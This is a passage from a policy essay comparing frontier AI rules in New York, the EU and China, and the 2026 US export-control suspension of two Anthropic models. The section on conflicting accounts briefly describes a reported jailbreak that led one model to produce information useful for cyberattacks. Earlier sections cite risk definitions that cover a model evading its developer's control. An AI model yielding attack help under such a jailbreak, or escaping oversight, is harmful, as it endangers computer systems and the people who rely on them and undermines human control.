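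New York's disclosure statement should be its easiest requirement to defend. Names, addresses and shareholdings are facts about the company, and businesses routinely file them with governments. The state also has a practical interest in this information, since officials need to know whom to contact and bill. The basic release report is nearly as easy to defend. A release date or a list of supported languages involves no opinion, and a company's intended use for its own product is ordinary commercial information.

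The risk summaries are a harder case. New York defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, including by evading its developer's control, to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Serious people disagree about whether current models pose any such risk. A developer that thought the risk fanciful would still have to publish a framework for assessing it in the state's vocabulary. That requirement resembles what the *X Corp.* court objected to.

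New York has several answers. The RAISE Act concerns the safety of a company's own product, whereas the social media law concerned what companies thought of other people's political speech. Much of a risk assessment is also factual. For example, a company can report that a model asked to find flaws in 40 programs found 31 (invented numbers), whatever the company believes about catastrophe. Whether that result is dangerous is a matter of opinion, but the Act lets each developer define its own thresholds, so the state does not dictate that judgment. Even if a court applied strict scrutiny, the state's interest in preventing mass deaths is stronger than most.

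New York can probably defend requiring companies to report tests they have run, but it has a weaker case for requiring them to say how likely a disaster is. The Act makes the second requirement somewhat less threatening by protecting statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, even if they prove wrong. Under its severability clause, the rest of the Act stays in force if courts strike down one part, so registration could survive without the risk summaries.

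### Lawsuits over neighbouring laws

The most relevant lawsuit concerns a different California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. xAI sued at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect, arguing that it took the company's trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak, and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and did not read it as a demand for xAI's opinions about data. The decision was preliminary, but it supports the distinction between facts and opinions. xAI also relies on the argument Monsanto made about its pesticide research. That argument would be harder to use against a release report in New York, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

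xAI and the US Justice Department also sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The state replaced the Act in May 2026 with a milder law based on notices, before any court had ruled, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Those suits changed the law without settling anything about the Constitution.

No court seems to have ruled on the New York, California or Illinois frontier laws by early December 2026, and two of the three had not yet taken effect. The largest developers have limited reason to sue. New York's legislature found that they had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. A company that publishes such a document voluntarily would have trouble showing that being required to publish it causes much harm, so a developer that rejects the premise of catastrophic risk would make a better plaintiff.

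### The attempts at preemption without a statute

Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

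The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the President nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. EPIC is mostly right. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but it cannot repeal a New York statute, and an agency can displace state law only within the authority that Congress has given it. The task force would still need a legal ground to win its suits. The grant condition instead puts financial pressure on states, because a state can keep its law but would lose the money.

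Congress could settle the matter but has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have since tried a narrower approach. Their first draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (4 June 2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it in court to attack state measures.

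The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July, would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that, under section 9(b), states could no longer place "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: how they disclose risks, whether outsiders audit them, and how they report incidents. Savings clauses would preserve generally applicable law, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and the states' own purchasing rules.

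New York's risk summaries and 72-hour deadline clearly fall within the clause's three areas, as do Illinois's audits. It is less clear whether registration does. Registering requires a company to list its addresses and owners, not to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents, so New York could argue that section 1428 survives even if the rest of its Act does not. A company would reply that registration exists only to administer the duties that Congress had removed. The word "new" also leaves room for dispute over whether the clause covers laws that states passed before the federal bill.

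On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws less protective than the federal one but keep those that are more protective. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Comparing deadlines is fairly easy, since 72 hours is plainly stricter than 15 days, but comparing registration requirements is much harder. Naming a company's shareholders may help officials without protecting anyone directly, and someone would have to decide whether that makes New York's law "more protective".

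The industry objects that a floor would preserve the patchwork of state laws it wants to end. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a panel on 1 December for a single standard for all fifty states. His group's economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. The frontier laws affect only a handful of developers, and New York and California already accept the same release report, so these laws' share of any such cost must be tiny. The examples of conflict Schruers gave on the panel concerned age verification, not frontier AI.

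At the same event, Fiefia defended state experiments and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes Fiefia's complaint as being about the "Frontier AI Act", but the three-year provision seems to be in the June draft. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, after which a separate preemption clause would matter less.

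Under New York's Act, DIGIT may recognise a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer could then report to the federal government and send New York a copy. The Act has no equivalent provision for the disclosure statement, so a company that registered with a federal office would still have to register in New York unless Congress decided otherwise.

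A Senate draft would let the government block a release, which would create an approval requirement. Its supporters would have to defend that requirement under the law of prior restraint, because *Zauderer* concerns only what a business must disclose.

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate, but they think the states may still move faster than Congress. Unless Congress acts in its last weeks, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect with no federal statute to displace them.

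## Model notices in the European Union and filings in China

The European Union requires developers to notify its executive, the European Commission, of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of New York's, and each notice covers a particular model, whereas New York registers the company. Chinese companies must file AI services with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before opening them to the public. Officials in both places call the procedure a notice or a filing, but a Chinese company usually cannot launch until the regulator has accepted its papers, while a developer in Europe can release its model without waiting for a reply.

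### The two-week notice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets basic duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and heavier duties for those with "systemic risk". *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises the Act's definition of systemic risk as risk from the abilities of the most capable models that could significantly affect the European market, through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers could not reliably apply such a loose definition to their own models, so the Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations.

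The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros. The Commission may change the threshold as the technology develops.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The second condition usually applies first. According to Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers reserve computing power in advance and so can know the total before training ends. If a developer signs a contract on 1 March for enough machines to perform 3 × 10^25 operations, with training to begin in May, it arguably already knows that the model will cross the threshold. It would then have to notify the Commission by 15 March, several weeks before the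 model exists.

The notice can be short. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the criterion, which for most models means an account of the training compute. The developer does not have to send the weights or name its customers.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption in the same notice, but it must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk even though it crossed the threshold. The Act ties systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the natural evidence is test results showing that the model is well behind them. This argument should get easier to make as the frontier advances, because a fixed compute threshold gradually covers models that are no longer exceptional. If the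 Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the heavier duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, including one below the threshold with equivalent abilities or impact. It considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 business users established in the EU have registered for the model. The Commission needs only their number for this test, so a developer can help without handing over a customer list.

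A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reassess it, but only after six months and with new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. This is slow for an industry where a model may be out of date within a year. However, the developer can keep the model on the market while it waits and can challenge the designation in the EU's courts.

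### The list and the fines

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, it seems to have published neither the list nor the number of notices it had received, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has rebutted the presumption. *Article 52* also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and confidential business information when it publishes the list. This protection matters because a developer may have to give notice months before it announces a model, and competitors would learn what it was training if the Commission listed the model immediately.

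The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, that is 600 million euros, far more than New York's daily penalties for failing to register.

The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under the Act, a request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information sought and a deadline. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

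### The Model Report

Officials learn from the notice that a powerful model is coming, but very little about what it can do. For information about its capabilities, they depend mainly on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. Most of the leading Western developers signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that they do.

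Signatories with systemic-risk models write two main documents. One, the framework, explains how the company identifies serious risks and decides which ones it will accept. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, the company must complete the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market and, within five business days of completing it, give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

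Each Model Report covers a single model. It describes the model and its behaviour, the risks the company found, the tests it ran, the safeguards it added and its reasons for releasing the model. It also includes reports by outside evaluators. The company must get the Model Report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for the release. For its most capable models, the company updates the Model Report at least every six months.

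The US state release reports are public and can be much shorter than the Model Report. Signatories in Europe publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk. European officials can therefore learn details that a developer would redact on its website, but outside researchers are less likely to notice a mistake.

The report must also cover the company's own use of the model, including in developing other models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that the Code does not specify what a company should disclose about such use. They suggest disclosing, among other things, the approximate number and seniority of employees with access. This is a sensible compromise between a list of names and no information, since officials mostly need to know how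 widely a company has shared an unreleased model internally.

The Code leaves each signatory to judge, by its own criteria, whether a model's risks are acceptable. If it concludes that they are not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until it has added safeguards and assessed the risks again. The AI Office can dispute the signatory's judgment later, but the signatory does not need the office to approve its Model Report before release. Even so, a company facing a fine of 3 percent of its turnover might well wait to hear that officials are satisfied.

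### Open-source models

The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of the basic duties. They do not have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give documentation to businesses that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The exemption covers models that people can freely use, study, change and share, and whose weights, architecture description and usage information are public. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer cannot claim the exemption if it charges for the model, limits it to research, or makes very large companies ask for a separate licence. Some well-known open-weight models do not qualify because their licences contain such terms.

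The exemption ends when a model poses a systemic risk. A volunteer group that publishes a small model can ignore most of the paperwork, but a group that published one trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it from theft before release, and report serious incidents. The best reason for the exemption is that people who can inspect a model need less documentation from its maker. This is a weak argument for waiving the heavier duties, because reading a model's weights does not reveal what it can do.

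The second reason, given in Recital 112, is that some safeguards are harder to add after release, so the notice is especially important for a model that its developer plans to release openly.

An open-weight developer can easily give notice, but some later duties are harder. It cannot recall published copies and will hear of an incident only if a user or journalist reports it. The Act sets no separate standard for what such a developer must do after release, so the Commission will have to decide how much effort is reasonable.

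### Reports of exploited software flaws

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has since 11 September 2026 required makers of software and connected devices to report a security flaw in their products when they learn that someone is actively exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go through a single platform to a national computer-security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

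Free-software groups objected strongly to the original 2022 proposal because they feared that volunteers would be treated as manufacturers if a company used their code or if they accepted donations. In December 2023, Debian's developers also publicly objected to the reporting requirement. Software projects normally keep a new flaw secret among the few people who can fix it, and publish it when the fix is ready. The developers argued that sending flaws to the authorities within a day would put many of them in one place, where a leak could expose users worldwide. They added that activists use Debian to protect themselves from authoritarian governments, a concern similar to the one behind the dissident test.

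Legislators addressed the first complaint almost completely. The Act does not cover free software that its developers supply outside the course of a business, or individuals who contribute to someone else's project. Legislators also created a new category, the "open-source software steward", for foundations and similar bodies that support software meant for commercial use. Stewards cannot be fined, but they must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws, though only to the extent that they help develop the product.

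The changes did less to address the complaint about secrecy. The early warning is still due within 24 hours, but the duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so most of the flaws that projects quietly repair never reach the authorities. The national team that receives a report may also delay passing it to other countries for good security reasons, but neither change helps people who distrust that team.

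The Cyber Resilience Act is more lenient toward free software than the AI Act. Both laws spare unpaid volunteers, but the Cyber Resilience Act gives open-source software stewards lighter duties even when millions of people depend on their software, while the AI Act removes an open-source developer's exemption once its model is powerful enough. The difference is defensible because a developer that can spend tens of millions of euros training a frontier model can probably manage to send a notice, whereas two unpaid programmers may maintain a library that much of the internet relies on.

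The early warning names the EU countries where the product is available, if the manufacturer knows them, but not its users. The manufacturer must warn affected users itself, so they get safety information without the government receiving a list of them.

### China's two filings

The Chinese word *bei'an*, usually translated as "filing" or "record-filing", covers two procedures for AI.

China's older filing requirement applies to algorithms. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's overview, traces it to March 2022 rules on recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video in a feed, and January 2023 rules on synthetic text, voices and images. A company must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which roughly means that it can influence what people think or move them to act. For synthetic content, both the companies that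 supply the technology and those that run the service must file.

The company must file within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the company's name, the field in which it uses the algorithm and a self-assessment report, according to Convergence Analysis's 2024 review of AI registries. The regulator then has 30 working days to register the algorithm and issue a number, or to explain what is missing. As written, this is an ordinary registration duty, since the company can launch before it files and officials have a deadline.

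The newer procedure, for generative AI offered to the public, works quite differently. The interim rules that took effect in August 2023 require services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing. The rules do not mention a separate filing for the model, but regulators developed one in practice, and companies must now complete it before launch.

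The application includes the security self-assessment, the terms of service, the rules for people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The main guide to the tests has been TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A national standard followed in 2025. TC260-003 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Others concern discrimination, trade secrets, personal rights and accuracy.

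The 2024 document sets these minimum tests:

- The company checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.
- It puts at least 1,000 questions to the model from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
- It keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those in the test.
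- It keeps at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those in the test.

The last test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss politics. The model should answer questions about China's political system, culture, history and heroes, among other subjects, but it also has to avoid some statements about the country.

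Officials also test the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the regulator was putting questions to models from start-ups and large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. An employee of one company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time without a clear explanation and passed the second time after months of guessing and adjustment. Although this is one company's experience, it describes an approval requirement, regardless of what the regulator calls it.

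### Filing numbers and waiting times

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 generative-AI services had completed the national filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications or features had completed a lighter registration with local offices, for products that directly use a model somebody else has already filed. A restaurant-booking app that sends its users' questions to a filed chatbot model would normally use the local registration.

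| | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for 2025 are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In the ten months after that, companies completed about 50 national filings a month, and the number of registered applications more than doubled. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) warns that the totals are not counts of models or companies. The register includes many modest services that are not frontier models, because China's registration requirement depends on a service's influence on the public rather than on training compute.

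Every product on the market must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number, prominently or on its information page. Users and app stores can then check whether a service is registered, much as McKernon and colleagues hoped business customers would.

*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a news item from February, reported that Beijing had completed filings for 216 large models and had cut the average time to two months by giving companies individual guidance. The city presented this as good service, and for applicants it probably is. But the delay matters only because companies have to wait, and a company's application could still take six months.

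Apple had to go through the process more than once. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports that Apple received approval to offer its Apple Intelligence features on iPhones in July 2026, and that Shanghai's regulator announced a registration for tablets and laptops on 9 November. Apple's partner Alibaba expected the features to reach users in December. A start-up with one product and a few months of funding could fail during such a wait, whereas a company as large as Apple can plan around separate registrations for phones and laptops.

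The regulator also acts against services already running. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of a national campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. It is unclear how many of those products had simply not filed.

### Downloadable weights and the export register

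The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there, so a developer that only publishes model weights does not clearly have to file. A company that downloads the weights and runs a public chatbot on them does have to file. Under the 2024 technical document, companies were also to build only on foundation models that had been filed, which gave open-weight developers a commercial reason to file even if the rules did not clearly require it.

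In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), announced on 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They took comments until 15 November. Meanwhile, starting on the day of the announcement, anyone exporting a listed technology had to register first, even if the export was already under way.

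To register, the exporter gives basic information about itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. It must register when it transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, comes under foreign control, or is specifically told to by the ministry. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that the form has fields for the end user and a secrecy grade, and that no earlier revision of the export list came with a temporary register.

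The draft covers the weights and other core technology of large models. According to ChinaTalk, a model qualifies if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, in which a model of that size or rank qualifies only if it was also trained on "important data", a legal term for data whose leak could harm national security or public safety.

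As of October 2026, no released Chinese model would have met the compute threshold. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, enough to require a notice in the EU but only a fifth of the Chinese export threshold. Four Chinese models exceeded the parameter threshold. The top-ten test is much less predictable because the draft does not specify whose ranking counts, and a model could become subject to export control because a rival's model fell in the ranking.

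The draft controls do not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or a research paper. A new open release is not yet public when the developer uploads it, so it would need a licence, but the Commerce Ministry promised to grant these licences automatically. Its spokesperson, in answers reposted by the news site ITHome, said companies could in most such cases export as soon as they reported. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an English-language article in the state newspaper Global Times, likewise describes exports proceeding "upon registration". The old American encryption rule made a similar distinction.

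An open release has no specific recipient to name, but the form has a space for explaining exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this space may be meant for open releases. If so, a developer could write that the recipient is the general public, and the ministry would learn about the release without getting a list of recipients. ChinaTalk also notes that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rule takes effect.

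These controls would not apply to hosted access. The spokesperson said letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface does not count as exporting it. Installing the model on machines abroad does count, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Unlike the CAC, which is concerned with the content a model produces for the Chinese public, the ministry evidently cares about who holds the weights.

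Within a week, two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had used the new procedure. A social media account run by the state broadcaster said they had completed registration and the steps for open-sourcing their models and licensing them abroad. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports MiniMax's statement that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models. The Business Times' headline, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), called this approval. Either "registration" or "approval" could be accurate. The announcement of the procedure gives the ministry no express power to refuse a registration, but a company that wants export licences later is unlikely to publish a model while officials are still asking questions about it.

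### Grounds, deadlines, appeals and secrecy

European officials mainly need to know how much compute a developer used and how capable the model is. Both can be checked, even if experts disagree about the tests. A Chinese official has to decide whether a model's answers respect core socialist values, and a company can only guess in advance what the official will think. That standard limits officials' discretion even less than the one the *Bernstein* panel criticised.

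The European grounds can also involve speech. The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", along with risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The Commission could try to use the manipulation category to influence what chatbots say about an election. It would have to justify its demands under a law that also protects freedom of expression, and the developer could take the dispute to court, but critics of the Act still have a fair reason to watch how officials apply the category.

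Deadlines matter less in Europe because a developer can release a model without waiting for the Commission's answer to its notice. If the Commission took a year to answer, the developer would only have to meet the heavier duties in the meantime, whereas in China the same delay would keep the service off the market.

Calling the procedure a "filing" may have removed some protection from Chinese companies. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, officials normally have 20 working days to decide on a licence, and they must give reasons for a refusal and tell the applicant how to challenge it. Ministries also cannot create new licences through their own rules, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI. Treating the procedure as a filing lets the regulator run something very close to a licensing system without clearly being bound by that law.

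A Chinese company can in principle ask for an official review or sue, but it has to bring its next model to the same regulator. A European developer also has to keep dealing with the Commission, but it risks less by suing because it can keep selling its model during the case, unless the Commission has ordered it to withdraw the model.

On paper, the two systems differ least on confidentiality. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and China's 2023 measures require assessors to keep business secrets and personal information confidential. How much a company trusts either rule will depend mostly on whether it has any recourse when officials break it.

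One practical advantage of the Chinese procedure is that officials question the model themselves before the public can use it, while the AI Office begins with a document the developer wrote. A government could adopt this kind of independent testing without copying the tests' political content or the power to delay a release. The EU already has the legal power to test models, but the Commission would usually use it after a model is on the market, which may be too late for open weights.

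## Federal early access and the suspension of two Anthropic models in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump invited AI developers to let the government test their most capable models before release, in an order that expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched off both models for all users that night.

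### Thirty days with an unreleased model

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and design a voluntary framework for early access. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

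The order's threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, so a developer has to ask whether it has passed it, whereas it can work out for itself whether it has passed New York's compute threshold. There is some reason for the secrecy, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could tune a model to score just below the threshold.

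A participating developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get early access, mainly to protect critical infrastructure. This last step goes further than a recipient report because officials help choose the recipients as well as learn who they are.

The 30 days run before the developer gives the model to those partners, so the public could wait much longer. If the government received a model on 1 March and the partners on 31 March, the general release might not come until May. The order also does not specify whether officials get a copy of the weights or only use the model on the developer's machines. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, lists the handling of weights among the terms that developers would have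 to negotiate.

An earlier draft of the executive order would have given the government 90 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the White House postponed the signing amid industry complaints of overregulation, then issued the weaker version. Leading developers release new models every few months, so a 90-day wait could have used up much of a model's lead over its rivals.

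Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from treating Section 3 as a licensing power, but the order elsewhere preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including Commerce's power over exports. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court.

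### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it to a much smaller group of customers, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The safeguards were meant largely to stop people from using Fable to break into computer systems.

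At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required the company to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to a foreign national, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

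The letter applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. The rule does not count American citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign, but it does count a French engineer on a temporary work visa. She would have needed a licence from Commerce to use a model at Anthropic's American offices, even if she had helped to build it.

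Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately imposes a new licence requirement on a single company, with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of computer chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular buyers in China. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because the restriction covered nearly everyone in the world.

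The letter cited two sources of authority, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. One was a regulation on exports for military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. This regulation is poor support for a ban that also covered civilians elsewhere, such as nurses in Canada, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he meant. The other was a clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This clause fits the ban better, but it still applies only to exports.

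The shutdown affected users abroad who depended on the model and had no part in the dispute. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) quotes a UK member of parliament saying that British hospitals, companies and researchers had already begun using Fable. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer.

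### Conflicting accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should prevent. According to IBTimes UK, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to produce information useful for cyberattacks. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, but it also competes with Anthropic for business customers, so it had reasons both to protect Fable and to damage it.

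David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". An official similarly said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the letter followed a failed attempt to get Anthropic to pause the release.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without the technique. Anthropic also noted that the US government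 had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A person familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

The two sides disagree about whether officials asked first and how serious the jailbreak was. The first disagreement may be partly about wording. IBTimes UK reports several calls between Amodei and senior officials, but Anthropic might not have taken a request to fix a jailbreak as a warning of a national security threat. Outsiders can't easily judge the second disagreement because neither side has published enough of the evidence. Anthropic's account is more specific, which makes it somewhat more credible, but the company also has an incentive to call a flaw in its new product minor.

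The government's explanations are also not very consistent with each other. If the problem was a jailbreak, Anthropic could fix it by improving the safeguards. But the official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, which Anthropic could not control. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a third explanation, from a single source, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

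Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge, because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February and the company was fighting that decision in court. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter and that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. These facts do not prove a bad motive, but the suspicion is very hard to dispel when officials act through private letters without stating their reasons.

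### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things Commerce might have been controlling: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest part of a model to bring under export law because they are a file that someone can copy and carry away. But customers of a hosted model like Fable never receive that file, so a control on weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including some of the researchers best able to fix the jailbreak.

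A model's answers might also count as exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool could fall under them. However, most answers have nothing to do with such tools, and the letter named the models rather than any kind of answer.

Commerce's case looks weakest on the question of access. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which the department explained that potential access to technology is not by itself a release of it. Commerce had also classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use of controlled technology under export law. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such use.

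Commerce could reply that access leaks the technology gradually. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, with great effort, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. Distillation better justifies restricting customers who send millions of suspicious requests than cutting off a student in Lisbon.

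The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for published software. This seems doubtful, because Anthropic had made only the service public and kept the weights secret. The exemption would help a developer that had posted its weights for anyone to download.

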